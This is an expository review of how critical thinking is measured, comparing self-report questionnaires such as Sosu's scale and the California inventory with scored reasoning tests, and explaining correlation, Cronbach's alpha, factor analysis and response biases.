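# Self-Reported Critical Thinking in Decision Making: How It Is Measured and Whether It Matches Performance

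## What critical thinking questionnaires and tests measure

Critical thinking is reasoned, reflective judgement about what to believe or do. Psychologists and educators have measured it since at least the 1920s. Some use tests, in which people solve problems that an examiner marks, and others use questionnaires, in which people describe their own thinking. A questionnaire takes a few minutes and needs no marking key, so researchers who study decision making often use one alone. Their conclusions then depend on how accurately people describe their own thinking.

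The Critical Thinking Disposition Scale is a set of 11 statements that people rate out of 5. In *The development and psychometric validation of a critical thinking disposition scale*, Sosu drew the statements from published lists of thinking dispositions and tested them on education students. One of them reads: "I usually check the credibility of the source of information before making judgments." A student who agrees with this statement gives it a 4, which is close to the average of 3.97 among students in *Strengthening adolescents' critical health literacy and scientific literacy*, a feasibility study in Switzerland.

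On the next page, she finds a puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? She writes down 10 cents, the number that comes to mind. That is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1, so 2*b* + 1 = 1.10 and *b* = 0.05, or 5 cents.

The student's questionnaire answer describes her behavior on many occasions that the researcher never saw, so nobody can mark it wrong. It depends on her memory, on what she counts as "usually" and on how she would like to appear. Her answer to the puzzle is a sample of her reasoning on one occasion, and anyone who can do the arithmetic can mark it. Neither answer disproves the other, because a person may carefully check where a news story came from and still write down the first number that occurs to her in a puzzle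 about sports equipment, while someone else may solve the puzzle but never check a source. Before researchers can treat the questionnaire as a guide to reasoning, they need to show, across many people, that high ratings and right answers go together.

### Definitions, and where decisions come into them

In *The Nature of Critical Thinking*, the philosopher Robert Ennis (2011) defines critical thinking as reasonable, reflective thinking "focused on deciding what to believe or ...". He lists what ideal critical thinkers are disposed to do and, separately, what they are able to do. Judging a source's credibility is one of the abilities he groups under bases for a decision, and he gives criteria for doing it well, such as the source's expertise, freedom from conflicts of interest, agreement with other sources and reputation. The student's questionnaire statement covers only whether she checks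 credibility, which she could do consistently while using bad criteria.

Peter Facione developed a different wording with a panel of 46 experts, about half of them philosophers, which he directed for the American Philosophical Association from February 1988 to November 1989. They used the Delphi method, in which the director circulates questions and the panellists' anonymised replies, and the panellists reconsider their views over several rounds, in this case six. Facione (1990), in *Critical Thinking*, reports that the panel defined critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment which results in interpretation, analysis ...", along with an explanation of the considerations behind the judgement. This definition does not mention decisions. The panel classed decision making alongside critical thinking, problem-solving and creative thinking as forms of higher-order thinking, and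 added that nobody had yet satisfactorily examined how these were related. Thirty years later, Facione (2020), in *Top 10 Critical Thinking FAQs*, restated the consensus as reflective judgement that considers evidence, context and methods "in order to decide what to believe or what to do", which is close to Ennis's definition.

The psychologist Diane Halpern defines critical thinking as the use of cognitive skills that "increase the probability of a desirable outcome". *Predicting Everyday Critical Thinking* (Butler, 2024) quotes this version of her definition. Halpern names making decisions as one of four activities, along with solving problems, formulating inferences and calculating likelihoods.

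These differences matter when writing a questionnaire about decisions. Under Ennis's definition, a statement about how someone decides is about critical thinking. Under the panel's 1990 wording, it is about a related activity, and the questionnaire's author should justify including it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* entry likewise says that for Facione the process ends in a judgement, while Ennis also allows it to end in an action. Halpern's definition sets the most demanding standard because it suggests comparing people's thinking with how things turn out for them.

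The Delphi panel also split over whether "critical thinking" includes habits as well as skills, which bears directly on the example of the student and her sources. Of the panel, 61% held that habits such as open-mindedness and diligence in seeking information are part of what the term means, while 30% wanted to keep it for the skills. Facione reports that the minority would still call someone who has the skills but "fails to check the credibility of sources" a critical thinker, though not a good one. The majority would not call a person who habitually leaves such skills unused a critical thinker at all. Researchers who accept the majority's definition therefore need more than a skills test, while those who accept the minority's have little reason to ask people about their habits.

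### Four kinds of measure

A disposition is a person's usual tendency to think critically, as distinct from the ability to do so. Questionnaires measure it through attitudes and preferences. The California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory includes statements such as "changing your mind is a sign of weakness", and respondents who disagree score higher.

Self-assessed ability is a person's own rating of how well they think. For example, a Chinese questionnaire that *How Do Critical Thinking Ability and Critical Thinking Disposition Relate* uses with university students includes the item "I appreciate my ability to think precisely." A respondent who agrees may think precisely or may only believe that they do.

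In self-reports of behaviour, respondents describe what they do or how often they do it. Lamm and Irani (2025) include the statement "I ask many questions when making a decision" in the *Critical Thinking Inventory manual*, and tell respondents that "there is not a right or wrong response". A response can still be inaccurate, because a person either asks many questions or does not, but the researcher cannot tell from the form whether it is.

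Tested skill is what a person shows when someone else scores her answers. Butler reprints an item from the Watson-Glaser II Critical Thinking Appraisal, a test that its publisher markets to employers. Test-takers read a short passage reporting that the number of people who work from home in the United States has grown by 39% in two years and 74% in five. They then rate the statement "Today, a majority of the employees in the US are virtual employees" as true, probably true, insufficient data, probably false or false. The passage gives the growth in the number of these workers but not their share of the workforce, so a reader who confuses the two will answer incorrectly.

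Actual questionnaires mix these kinds together. The Chinese statement about precise thinking is part of a disposition inventory, where it counts towards "self-confidence". The Delphi panel included confidence in one's own ability to reason among the dispositions of a good critical thinker, but this means a respondent can raise her disposition score by thinking well of herself. *Development of the Critical Thinking Toolkit (CriTT)* describes a questionnaire for psychology students at the University of Derby in which one 17-statement subscale, "confidence in critical thinking", combines belief in one's ability with reports of what one does. Sosu's statement about checking sources describes a behaviour but counts towards a disposition score. *From Critical Thinking to Passive Acceptance*, a study of students who use generative AI, states explicitly that Sosu's scale assesses habitual tendency,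 not reasoning ability. Not every study that borrows such a scale is this careful, so the statements in a scale are a better guide to what it measures than its name.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assessment* supplement, David Hitchcock describes the main objection to all self-report. Anyone can see which answer to "How open-minded are you?" will earn the best score. A less direct question, such as how often respondents pay close attention to views they disagree with, is harder to fake deliberately, but respondents may still deceive themselves or not know how they think.

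Tests, however, show only what people can do when an examiner gives them a problem and tells them to solve it, and much of everyday critical thinking consists in noticing a problem unprompted. Butler gives the example of a person who understands that correlation does not prove causation but still accepts medical advice based on a correlation. One of Facione's expert panellists saw a related difficulty with self-regulation, the monitoring and correcting of one's own reasoning. Facione's full report records the panellist's remark that standard paper-and-pencil instruments can hardly assess it, because the thinker is applying her other skills to her own thinking. An obvious alternative is to ask people how they monitor and correct their reasoning.

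### The tests that serve as yardsticks

To check whether a questionnaire agrees with performance, researchers usually use one of a handful of tests. One is Facione's California Critical Thinking Skills Test. According to EdInstruments' *California Critical Thinking Skills Test (CCTST)* page, the early version had 34 multiple-choice items divided among analysis, evaluation and inference, the three skills the Delphi panel had agreed on almost unanimously. The version that Butler reviews has 40 scenarios, takes 55 minutes, and adds scores for skills such as induction, deduction and numeracy.

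The Watson-Glaser appraisal is older, with a first version dating from 1925, and organisations have long used it in hiring and promotion. The current version has 40 questions and takes about half an hour. The questions cover inference, assumptions, deduction, interpretation and the evaluation of arguments, so a high score mainly shows that someone reads short texts carefully.

Decisions have a larger place in the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment. Butler, Dwyer and colleagues (2012), in *The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment and real-world outcomes*, describe a version with 25 everyday scenarios, five of them on decision making and problem solving. In one scenario, a newspaper reports several crimes by repeat offenders who had left prison early, and a man demands that the parole board be fired. Test-takers first write down two questions they would ask before deciding about the board,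 then rate how much each question on a ready-made list would help. A grader, following prompts on a computer, gives credit for written questions that would inform the decision, such as how many comparable parolees commit crimes in similar cities or how the present board's record compares with a former board's. Total scores run from 0 to 194. Test-takers therefore have to produce useful questions, rather than just report that they ask many, as Lamm and Irani's respondents do. The publisher has since retired the test.

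The Cognitive Reflection Test, which the economist Shane Frederick published in 2005, is the shortest of the four. It has three problems, including the bat and the ball, and is scored by the number of correct answers. Each problem has a wrong answer that comes to mind easily, so the test identifies people who stop to question their first answer. Psychologists call quick thinking of this kind Type 1 and slower, deliberate thinking Type 2, and several equate critical thinking with Type 2. *Development of the Critical Thinking Toolkit (CriTT)* cites work in which scores on the three problems correlated at .42 with avoiding bias across 15 classic reasoning tasks, which is high for such a short test. But the test has no questions about sources or arguments, and a wrong answer may come from weak arithmetic as well as from haste.

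### How to read the numbers

Critical thinking is a construct, a quality that researchers infer from answers to a set of questions rather than observe directly. Most of the evidence about whether two measures reflect the same construct consists of correlations (*r*), which range from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that a straight-line relationship gives no help in predicting a person's score on one measure from their score on the other, and a correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other exactly.

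In one set of results that Butler reports, nursing students' Watson-Glaser scores correlated with their grade averages at *r* = .30. Squaring the figure gives the shared variance, 0.09, which means that the two sets of scores have 9% of their variation in common. A head count is easier to picture. Take 100 students who scored above the median on the test, in other words in the upper half. If test scores had nothing to do with grades, about 50 of the 100 would also have grades in the upper half. At *r* = .30, provided both sets of scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 60 would. The proportion is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians, and it rises slowly:

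| Correlation (*r*) | Shared variance | Of 100 people above the median on one measure, number above it on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 |
| .10 | 1% | 53 |
| .30 | 9% | 60 |
| .50 | 25% | 67 |
| .70 | 49% | 75 |
| .90 | 81% | 86 |

A correlation of .30 can be useful to someone who studies large groups but nearly useless to someone who wants to judge one applicant, since judgments based on it would be wrong for 40 of every 100 people. Statistical significance is a poor guide to how useful a correlation is. In a sample of 1,000 people, a correlation of .07 passes the usual threshold, but it raises the number of correct judgments per 100 only from 50 to 52. In small samples, the estimate itself is imprecise. With the 133 participants in the Derby study, an observed *r* of .30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .14 to .45.

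Reliability is the consistency of a score across occasions, graders or the items of one questionnaire. For consistency across items, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1; many treat .70 as the minimum. In its standardised form, alpha = *k*·*r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r̄*), where *k* is the number of items and *r̄* is the average correlation between pairs of them. Readers of questionnaire studies often miss that alpha rises with the number of items even when the average correlation stays the same. The Derby subscale that mixes confidence with behaviour has an alpha of .92, but this does not prove that its 17 statements measure one thing, because an average correlation of only about .40 between them is enough to produce that value.

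A high alpha also does not show what the items measure. Hitchcock gives the standard example of a bathroom scale that is reliable but wrong because it consistently under-reports a person's weight. Validity concerns whether a score means what its users take it to mean, and it applies to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular purpose. The same questionnaire might be a valid measure of how students see themselves but not of how well they reason.

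Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same or a closely related construct. *Critical Analytic Thinking Skills* (Elson, Hartman and colleagues, 2018) reports evidence on it for a new reasoning test for US government analysts. The test's parts correlated at .70 to .90 with established reasoning tests, and at .30 to .40 with measures the researchers expected to capture something different. A correlation of .35 is therefore disappointing only if the two measures are supposed to capture the same ability. It would be unreasonable, though, to expect .90 from a questionnaire, since even the written and multiple-choice answers on Halpern's assessment correlated at only .39 to .51. Agreement between two questionnaires needs particular caution, because people who rate themselves generously on one will probably do so on the other. This effect, called shared method variance, can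 raise the correlation regardless of how well people think critically.

Criterion validity is agreement with the outcome that a measure is supposed to predict, which here is how well people reason or decide. (Some writers also count agreement with another test of the same construct.) Elson and colleagues cite a sample of 142 managers in which Watson-Glaser scores correlated at .23 with supervisors' ratings of the managers' judgement and decision making. At that correlation, about 57 of every 100 managers in the upper half on the test would be in the upper half of the ratings. This is a modest result for a test with a scoring key, which may be partly because supervisors' ratings are an imperfect record of who decides well. Random error in either measure lowers a correlation. If two measures each have a reliability of .80, even a perfect relationship between the underlying qualities will show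 up as a correlation of about .80. If one reliability drops to .50, the highest correlation they can be expected to show is about .63. Some researchers correct their figures upwards to allow for this, so corrected and uncorrected correlations are not directly comparable.

Correlations also cannot show whether a group as a whole overrates itself, because they depend on where people stand relative to one another. If every student in a class overrated herself by the same amount, the correlation between self-ratings and test scores would not change. To detect the overrating, a researcher has to ask each student for an estimate in the units of the test, such as the number of problems solved, and compare it with her score.

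## How the questionnaires were built and checked

Developers usually begin with more statements than they need. They ask experts to review the statements, test them on a few hundred people, most often students, and keep the ones that meet statistical criteria. When researchers later call a questionnaire "valid and reliable", they are normally referring to this work. Most of it consists of comparing people's answers with their other answers to the same questionnaire, so a questionnaire can pass these checks even when the answers are a poor guide to how people think.

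### Writing and reviewing the statements

The California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory grew out of Facione's Delphi panel. According to Orhan (2023) in *Investigating Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of Sosu Critical Thinking Disposition Scale*, the panel listed 19 dispositions, which Facione and a co-author reduced to seven. These are truth-seeking, open-mindedness, analyticity (valuing reasons and evidence), systematicity (approaching questions in an orderly way), self-confidence, inquisitiveness and maturity of judgement. Each has its own subscale of 9 to 12 statements. Respondents rate all 75 statements on six points from "disagree totally" to "agree totally", with no neutral option. Butler quotes a statement about whether it is important to the respondent "to figure out what people really mean by what they say". Maturity is the subscale closest to decision making,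 and *Development and psychometric properties of the critical thinking attitude scale in Italian college students* links it to the ability to make wise decisions.

Sosu started with 24 statements and kept 11. Seven measure "critical openness", a willingness to consider new ideas and to change one's mind when the evidence is good ("I am often on the lookout for new ideas"). The other four measure "reflective scepticism", a habit of questioning evidence and learning from experience. The statement about checking the credibility of sources belongs to the second group and is close to decision making because people do this checking before they make a judgement.

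Nair wrote the Critical Thinking Self-Assessment Scale for a doctoral thesis. It covers skills rather than dispositions, specifically the six that the Delphi panel named: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation. The original has 115 statements, and some people needed more than an hour to complete it, so a later team cut it to 60. Respondents report how often they do what each statement describes when they face a problem, from 0 (never) to 6 (always). Several statements concern decisions, such as "I figure out the pros and cons of a solution before accepting it". Some statements mix habit with confidence, so someone who rejects badly supported solutions, but hesitantly, cannot accurately answer "I confidently reject an alternative solution when it lacks evidence".

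The fourth instrument is the Critical Thinking Inventory of Lamm and Irani, which has 20 statements rated on five points. According to the University of Georgia's *Critical Thinking Inventory (CTI)* page, the research behind it began at the University of Florida in the early 2000s, and the inventory moved to Georgia in 2025. The Florida researchers first developed a disposition questionnaire with subscales for engagement, maturity and innovativeness. The university's extension service, UF/IFAS Extension, reports that the innovativeness subscale remained unreliable despite revisions, and that people kept questioning the idea of a high or low disposition. After ten years the researchers decided to measure critical thinking *style* instead, or how a person thinks critically, on a range from engagement to seeking information. Style scores don't rank people from worse to better thinkers, so researchers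 need a different measure to find out which of two people thinks more critically.

Two of the Georgia statements mention decisions. One is about asking many questions, and the other reads "I try to consider the facts without letting my biases affect my decisions". To answer the second accurately, respondents would have to know when they are biased. Two more statements are about confidence: "I am a good problem solver" and "I am confident that I can reach a reasonable conclusion". The California inventory has a whole subscale for self-confidence. In the 28-statement Chinese version that Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) used in *The relationship between academic passions and critical thinking in a Chinese college student sample*, this subscale includes "when making decisions, others expect me to establish applicable criteria". Respondents may agree with that statement because they reason well,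 or for an unrelated reason, such as being the oldest in their study group.

Expert review is meant to catch statements that do not fit the definition. In *Translation and Validation of a Turkish Version of the California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory* (İskifoğlu and Ağazade, 2013), five experts rated every statement from 1 to 4 for relevance, clarity, simplicity and ambiguity. The content validity index is the share of ratings that are 3 or 4. Six subscales reached the required .90, but open-mindedness reached only .83. The experts were assessing the wording, so their ratings do not measure whether students answered honestly.

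### Factor analysis and the number of factors in Sosu's scale

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding which statements vary together and so may measure the same thing. The presumed common cause is called a factor, and the strength of a statement's connection with it is called its loading. Suppose two statements load .70 and .60 on the same factor. The predicted correlation between answers to them is then .70 × .60 = .42. If they instead load on two different factors that correlate at .30, the predicted correlation is .70 × .60 × .30, or about .13.

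In exploratory factor analysis, researchers let the computer group the statements. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify the groups beforehand and check how closely the predicted correlations match the observed ones. Two measures of fit are common. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which no statements are related. A CFI of 1 is perfect, and researchers commonly require at least .90, or .95 for a good fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the mismatch relative to the number of ways the model could have been wrong. Lower is better, and many researchers accept values up to .08.

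Sosu ran an exploratory factor analysis on the answers of 467 students, dropped 13 of the 24 statements, and then tested the resulting two factors on another 371 students. The second sample is a strength because an exploratory analysis always picks up some chance patterns in its sample. The CFI was .93 for undergraduates and .94 for graduate students, after Sosu allowed two openness statements to correlate for reasons other than their shared factor.

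Later researchers have disagreed about whether the scale has one factor or two. Orhan's review lists three studies, from the United States, Spain and Brazil, that support one factor, but Orhan's own Turkish data support two. Among 516 undergraduates, the two-factor model had a CFI of .967, against .932 for the one-factor model. Among 249 graduate students, the values were .980 and .904. For most purposes the choice of model makes little difference, because the two factors overlap heavily. They correlated at .93 in the Spanish study. For the earlier example of statements with loadings of .70 and .60, the one-factor model predicts a correlation of .42 and the two-factor model predicts .39, a difference that takes a lot of data to detect.

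It is harder to settle what the factors are this way, because the analysis only groups the statements. Researchers name each group by reading its statements and deciding what they seem to be about. In *Validating a critical thinking scale*, Olmedo-Moreno, Romero-Díaz de la Guardia and colleagues (2026) gave Sosu's 11 statements to 879 vocational students in Spain and also found two factors, which they named "executive function" and "reflective thinking". Their CFI was .883, below the usual minimum, but they still concluded that the scale was reliable and valid.

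### The dispute over the California inventory

The seven subscales of the California inventory have been less reliable than its developers reported. The developers found alphas of .72 to .80 for the subscales and .90 for the full inventory. When Orhan pooled results from many studies, the estimates were .56 to .74 for the subscales and .83 for the full inventory. Most of the subscales were below the conventional minimum of .70.

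Several re-analyses have failed to find seven distinct dispositions, which makes the low reliability matter more. In a sample of 800 nursing and biology undergraduates at an American university, four factors emerged instead of seven. Cutting the inventory from 75 statements to 25 raised the share of variation that the factors explained from 27% to about 45%, which means many of the 50 removed statements contributed little. Butler notes that the publisher still advertises the original seven dispositions.

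In İskifoğlu and Ağazade's Turkish study of 583 trainee teachers, all seven subscales were internally consistent, with alphas between .81 and .90, better than in the original. But the seven-factor model fit the data poorly, with a CFI of only .66. The researchers raised the CFI to .76 by removing three subscales, including analyticity, which had the highest alpha. They then deleted 20 weak statements from the remaining four subscales, which left 22 of the 75 statements and raised the CFI to .92. Finally, they allowed three pairs of statements to be related for reasons outside the model, and the CFI reached .95.

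Alpha could not have revealed the problem because it depends on how strongly the statements within a subscale correlate with each other, not on whether they correlate just as strongly with statements in other subscales. The RMSEA did not reveal it either, since it was acceptable (.069) even for the original model. The total score's alpha of .87 implies an average correlation of only about .08 between pairs of statements, and when most correlations are that small, even a poor model will predict most of them fairly closely. The CFI is stricter here because a model scores well on it only by fitting clearly better than a model that assumes no correlations at all.

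İskifoğlu and Ağazade nevertheless suggest that researchers may use the full seven-part inventory because of its alphas and expert ratings. That is hard to justify, since neither is evidence that the inventory has seven parts. Their shortened version also needs testing on new data, because they made every adjustment using the same 583 sets of answers.

Some evidence does support separate subscales. Wan Sulaiman, Abdul Rahman and Dzulkifli (2010) tested a Malaysian adaptation on 425 students and reported that exploratory and confirmatory analyses both supported seven factors. Wang and colleagues obtained a good fit (CFI = .95) for their Chinese version, though it has only six subscales and 28 statements. The structure evidently depends on the translation, the selection of statements and the sample. A researcher who claims that a group is strong in truth-seeking but weak in analyticity therefore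 needs to show that the questionnaire measures the two separately in that group. The total score is safer to use, but it adds together answers that are only weakly related.

### Retesting, translating and comparing groups

Researchers check a questionnaire's stability by giving it to the same people twice. *Assessment of the psychometric properties of the Vietnamese version of the Critical Thinking Disposition Scale* reports a retest coefficient of .98 for nursing students who completed Sosu's scale, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. That is extremely high for a psychological measure, and the students may partly have remembered their first answers. Even perfect agreement would not show that the answers are accurate.

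Before translating the California inventory, the Turkish researchers reviewed the intended meaning of each statement with Facione. They then had it translated into Turkish and back into English, compared the two English versions, and repeated the cycle three times. Back-translation is good at catching changes in meaning, but less good at catching statements that mean the same in both languages and are easier to agree with in one of them.

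Tests of measurement invariance check statistically whether a questionnaire works the same way in different populations. Researchers first test whether the same statements group together in each population. Then they test whether the loadings are equal, meaning that each statement is tied equally closely to its factor in every population. Last, they test whether people with the same underlying disposition give the same average answer to each statement, whichever population they belong to. Comparing average scores is justified only if the questionnaire passes this third test. For example, if men and women who are equally open-minded differ in how readily they say they enjoy debate, a statement about debate will make one group look more open-minded.

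A total of 531 students from five countries answered the 60-statement version of Nair's scale in Greek, Portuguese, Romanian, German or English. The developers showed that it worked the same way for men and women but did not test it across countries or languages, so they have no basis for comparing Greek students with Portuguese ones, for example. Even a test across countries would have a limit, because if everyone in one country rated themselves half a point higher on every statement, the test could not distinguish this from a real difference of half a point.

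### What a high alpha leaves open

Alpha is the figure that studies most often report in support of their questionnaires. Rearranging the formula in the previous section gives the average correlation between items that an alpha implies: *r̄* = alpha / (*k* − (*k* − 1)·alpha). The table shows the results for five questionnaires. The Florida disposition questionnaire, which preceded the Georgia inventory, appears twice because *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and the relationship between critical thinking tendencies and social intelligence* reports both the alpha from the questionnaire's Turkish adaptation and a much higher one from a new sample of sports science students.

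| Questionnaire | Statements | Alpha | Implied average correlation between statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California inventory, English original | 75 | .90 | .11 |
| Florida questionnaire, Turkish adaptation | 25 | .88 | .23 |
| Sosu's scale, second sample | 11 | .81 | .28 |
| Self-Assessment Scale, short version | 60 | .969 | .34 |
| Florida questionnaire, sports science students | 25 | .967 | .54 |
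| Critical Thinking Diagnostic Scale, Chinese nurses | 16 | .986 | .81 |

The California inventory has a higher alpha than Sosu's scale because it has nearly seven times as many statements, even though they are much less closely related to one another. The two Florida rows show that alpha depends on the sample as well as the questionnaire, so a researcher cannot reuse a value from an earlier study. A questionnaire can also have a good alpha but a poor factor structure. In *Preservice Mathematics Teachers' Problem-Solving Self-Efficacy, Critical Thinking Disposition, and Mathematical Creativity Self-Efficacy*, the same kind of three-part disposition questionnaire had an alpha of .90, but neither a one-factor model nor a three-part model reached a CFI of .85.

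The highest alpha in the table, .986, is the least reassuring. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Factors Associated With Medication Safety Competence Among Clinical Nurses in China*, after giving the Critical Thinking Diagnostic Scale (CTDS, unrelated to Sosu's scale of the same abbreviation) to 1,228 hospital nurses. The scale's 16 statements are supposed to cover five areas: recognising problems, clinical decision making, setting priorities, planning care, and carrying out and improving it. They concluded from the alpha that the scale was sufficiently valid as well as reliable.

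An average correlation of .81 is extremely high for single statements on different subjects. Any five of the sixteen, if they were equally closely related, would already have produced an alpha of about .96, so the other eleven added almost nothing to it. Several things could produce an alpha this high. Nurses who are good at recognising problems may nearly always be just as good at planning care. The statements may be so alike that people read them as the same question. Or many nurses may have formed a general impression of themselves, or wanted to finish quickly, and chosen more or less the same option for every statement.

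The scores give some reason to suspect the last two. Zhang and colleagues divided the nurses into four groups by their answers to a second questionnaire, on medication safety. The 541 nurses in the highest group averaged 93.4 out of 96 for critical thinking, or about 5.8 out of 6 per statement. Those in the lowest group averaged about 4.1. Since one group chose mostly sixes and the other mostly fours, answers to any two statements were bound to correlate. The medication safety questionnaire was also a self-rating, with an even higher alpha of .994, so shared method variance may account for much of the link between the two questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues found that critical thinking scores predicted medication safety competence, but they could not tell whether high scorers thought well or just rated themselves highly.

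Even checks called convergent validity often use only the answers to the questionnaire itself. Orhan assessed it using the average variance extracted, which is the average of the squared loadings, and a reliability coefficient. Both are calculated from the answers to Sosu's 11 statements alone, so neither shows whether the scores agree with any other measure. Other researchers have compared questionnaires with other measures, but these were mostly questionnaires too, such as the Need for Cognition Scale, which measures how much people enjoy thinking.

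### Distortions in the answers, and their remedies

Hitchcock objected that respondents can see which answer looks best. Survey researchers call the tendency to give that answer social desirability. *The Dual Effects of Critical Thinking Disposition on Worry*, a study that used a Japanese questionnaire, notes that the California inventory's developers thought this tendency might be a greater risk in Japan.

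The simplest remedy is anonymity, which removes the incentive to impress a teacher or employer but not the wish to think well of oneself. The Chinese nurses answered anonymously, although managers had posted the invitation in their work chat groups, and a large share still gave near-perfect ratings. Some researchers add statements such as "I have never been late". Hardly anyone could honestly agree with all of them, so the researchers adjust the other scores of people who do. This catches some exaggeration, but it also penalises people who really are as conscientious as they claim.

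People also differ in how readily they agree with statements of any kind. All 20 statements in the Georgia inventory describe the respondent favourably, so a person who agrees with everything looks like an excellent thinker. Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements prevents this. *The comprehensive influence of critical thinking disposition and problem-solving ability on the labor literacy of adolescents* uses a Chinese version of the California inventory with 30 favourable and 40 unfavourable statements, each worth 1 to 6 points. Someone who strongly agrees with all of them gets 6 points for each favourable statement and 1 for each unfavourable one, a total of 220 out of 420. The study treats scores between 211 and 279 as unclear.

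Mixing statements that a good critical thinker should accept with ones she should reject can distort the correlations between subscales, and this probably happened in Wang and colleagues' shorter Chinese version. Truth-seeking and maturity correlated at .55 with each other, but at between −.17 and .13 with the other four subscales, although one would expect students who seek the truth to be more inquisitive and analytical than others. The sample statements suggest that wording is the reason. The example for truth-seeking is "when analyzing a problem, I seek only facts that support my point of view", and the one for maturity is "the best way to solve a problem is to ask others for the answer". A good critical thinker should reject both, but accept the examples from the other subscales. A student who tends to agree with whatever she reads will therefore score high on four subscales and low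 on two. Obsessive passion for studying, measured with statements such as "I have difficulties controlling my urge to engage in my studies", also correlated positively with the four subscales and at about −.37 with the other two. Real differences between students could explain some of this, but the factors found in a mixed questionnaire may partly reflect the direction of the wording.

Wang and colleagues also included two items that told respondents which option to choose. They excluded the 128 of 826 students who failed this check. Losing more than 15% of a sample suggests that careless answering is common enough to matter, and such items are easy to add. However, they don't identify people who read every statement attentively but misjudge themselves.

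Respondents also have to compare themselves with somebody. A student who says she is inquisitive usually means more inquisitive than the people around her, so moving to a more demanding university could lower her rating without changing her behaviour. This makes averages hard to interpret. *Critical Thinking Disposition in Chinese Students* (Guo, Fan and Xu, 2026) combined 491 studies with 146,625 participants and found average scores between 3.68 and 3.91 on a six-point scale, a little above the midpoint of 3.5. Scores also varied with the type of university and the year of study. The large sample makes the average precise, but if students mainly compare themselves with classmates, we can't tell from it whether Chinese students are more or less disposed to think critically than students elsewhere.

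Researchers can reduce this effect with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people whom every respondent also rates. If one student gives a moderately curious character a 3 and another gives the same character a 5, the researcher can adjust for that difference when comparing their self-ratings. This adjustment depends on both students understanding the description the same way and judging themselves as strictly as they judge the character.

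Vague response options make comparison even harder. On the short version of Nair's scale, 3 means "usually", 4 means "often" and 5 means "frequently". Many English speakers would put "usually" above "often", and few could say how "often" differs from "frequently". Asking for a number within a set period, such as how many sources a person read before her last large purchase, gives everyone the same unit. But it relies more on memory, and a count of sources doesn't show whether they were any good.

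The hardest problem is that respondents may not know the standard they are supposed to apply. One of Nair's statements is about working out the unstated assumptions in someone's reasoning, and another is about using both deductive and inductive reasoning. Students averaged 3.63 and 4.00 out of 6 on these, but some of them may not know what the terms mean. The developers of the short version suggest that reporting results for groups instead of individuals can overcome the biases of self-report. Averaging cancels errors that go in opposite directions, but if most students in a class overrate themselves, the class average will be too high. Defining the terms on the form helps with vocabulary, but a student who overlooks most unstated assumptions still can't count the ones she overlooked. Measuring that requires giving her an argument and seeing which assumptions she spots.

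## Questionnaires compared with reasoning tests

Several research teams have given the same people a critical thinking questionnaire and a scored test. The experts on Facione's Delphi panel expected the two sets of scores to correlate strongly. Ten years after the panel finished, Facione (2000) wrote in *The Disposition Toward Critical Thinking* that the available instruments had not yet shown a strong correlation.

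### The two California instruments

Facione's team based both the California disposition inventory and the California skills test on the panel's work, so these two should agree if any questionnaire and test do. Each question on the skills test is multiple choice, with one answer that counts as correct. Facione collected results from five groups of people who had taken both.

| Group | People | Correlation | Of 100 people above the median on the inventory, number above it on the test |
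|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth-grade school students | 193 | .41 | 63 |
| Nursing undergraduates | 328 | .32 | 60 |
| Nursing students starting their programmes | 1,557 | .20 | 56 |
| Nursing students finishing their programmes | 793 | .17 | 55 |
| Accounting professionals | 133 | .09 | 53 |

The results for students starting and finishing their programmes deserve the most weight, because there are far more of these students and their data came from 50 college nursing programmes across the United States. At a correlation of .20, the two scores share 4% of their variation. If a college picked the upper half of its new students on the inventory to get the better reasoners, 44 of every 100 chosen would be in the lower half on the test.

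Chance is unlikely to explain why the correlation differs between the school students and the new nursing students. Given the sample sizes, the true correlation was probably between .29 and .52 for the school students and between .15 and .25 for the nursing students. Selection may explain some of the difference, because a correlation shrinks when the people in a sample are more alike. If test scores in a college were only half as spread out as in the tenth grade, a correlation of .41 would fall to about .22. The accountants, who averaged 21.7 on the test, may be an extreme case of this.

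Differences in reading ability could also raise the correlation, for reasons that have little to do with critical thinking. The skills test assumes a tenth-grade reading level, which some tenth-graders have not reached. These students would do badly on the test, and might also lose points on the inventory by misreading its negatively worded statements.

Facione also checked whether each disposition was linked to a matching skill, such as analyticity to skill in analysis. Of the 35 correlations between the seven dispositions and five skill scores, 33 were positive and statistically significant, but none was higher than .194. The two exceptions were self-confidence with analysis and self-confidence with evaluation. With more than 1,300 students, a correlation of about .05 is enough for significance, so students' confidence in their reasoning had almost no connection with how well they analysed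 or evaluated on the test.

Scores on the disposition inventory at the start of the nursing programme correlated at .23 with test scores at the end. Facione concluded that students with a stronger initial disposition had developed their skills more, but the correlation cannot establish this, because students with higher disposition scores already did slightly better on the test when they arrived (.20). They would probably still have done better at the end if everyone had improved equally. To show that disposition helps skills grow, researchers would have to compare students who started with the same test score.

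### Arguments, syllogisms and dilemmas

The Derby questionnaire described in *Development of the Critical Thinking Toolkit (CriTT)* allows a closer comparison, because it covers a skill that the researchers also tested. One statement in its confidence subscale is "I can evaluate the arguments of others well". The 133 psychology students then rated the quality of 19 arguments on a four-point scale. In one item, a person claims that only a mother can give young children the care they need. A second person replies that women with fulfilling careers are confident parents, and the first answers that most women work out of necessity. Students rated that last answer.

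The researchers calculated how closely each student's ratings followed those of an expert panel, and how closely they followed the opinions the student had given earlier on the same topics. The first score measures how well the student judges arguments, and the second measures bias. This method scores actual performance, but the key consists of expert opinion, and a student might have good reasons to disagree with it. Nineteen ratings per student is also a small number for estimating two scores.

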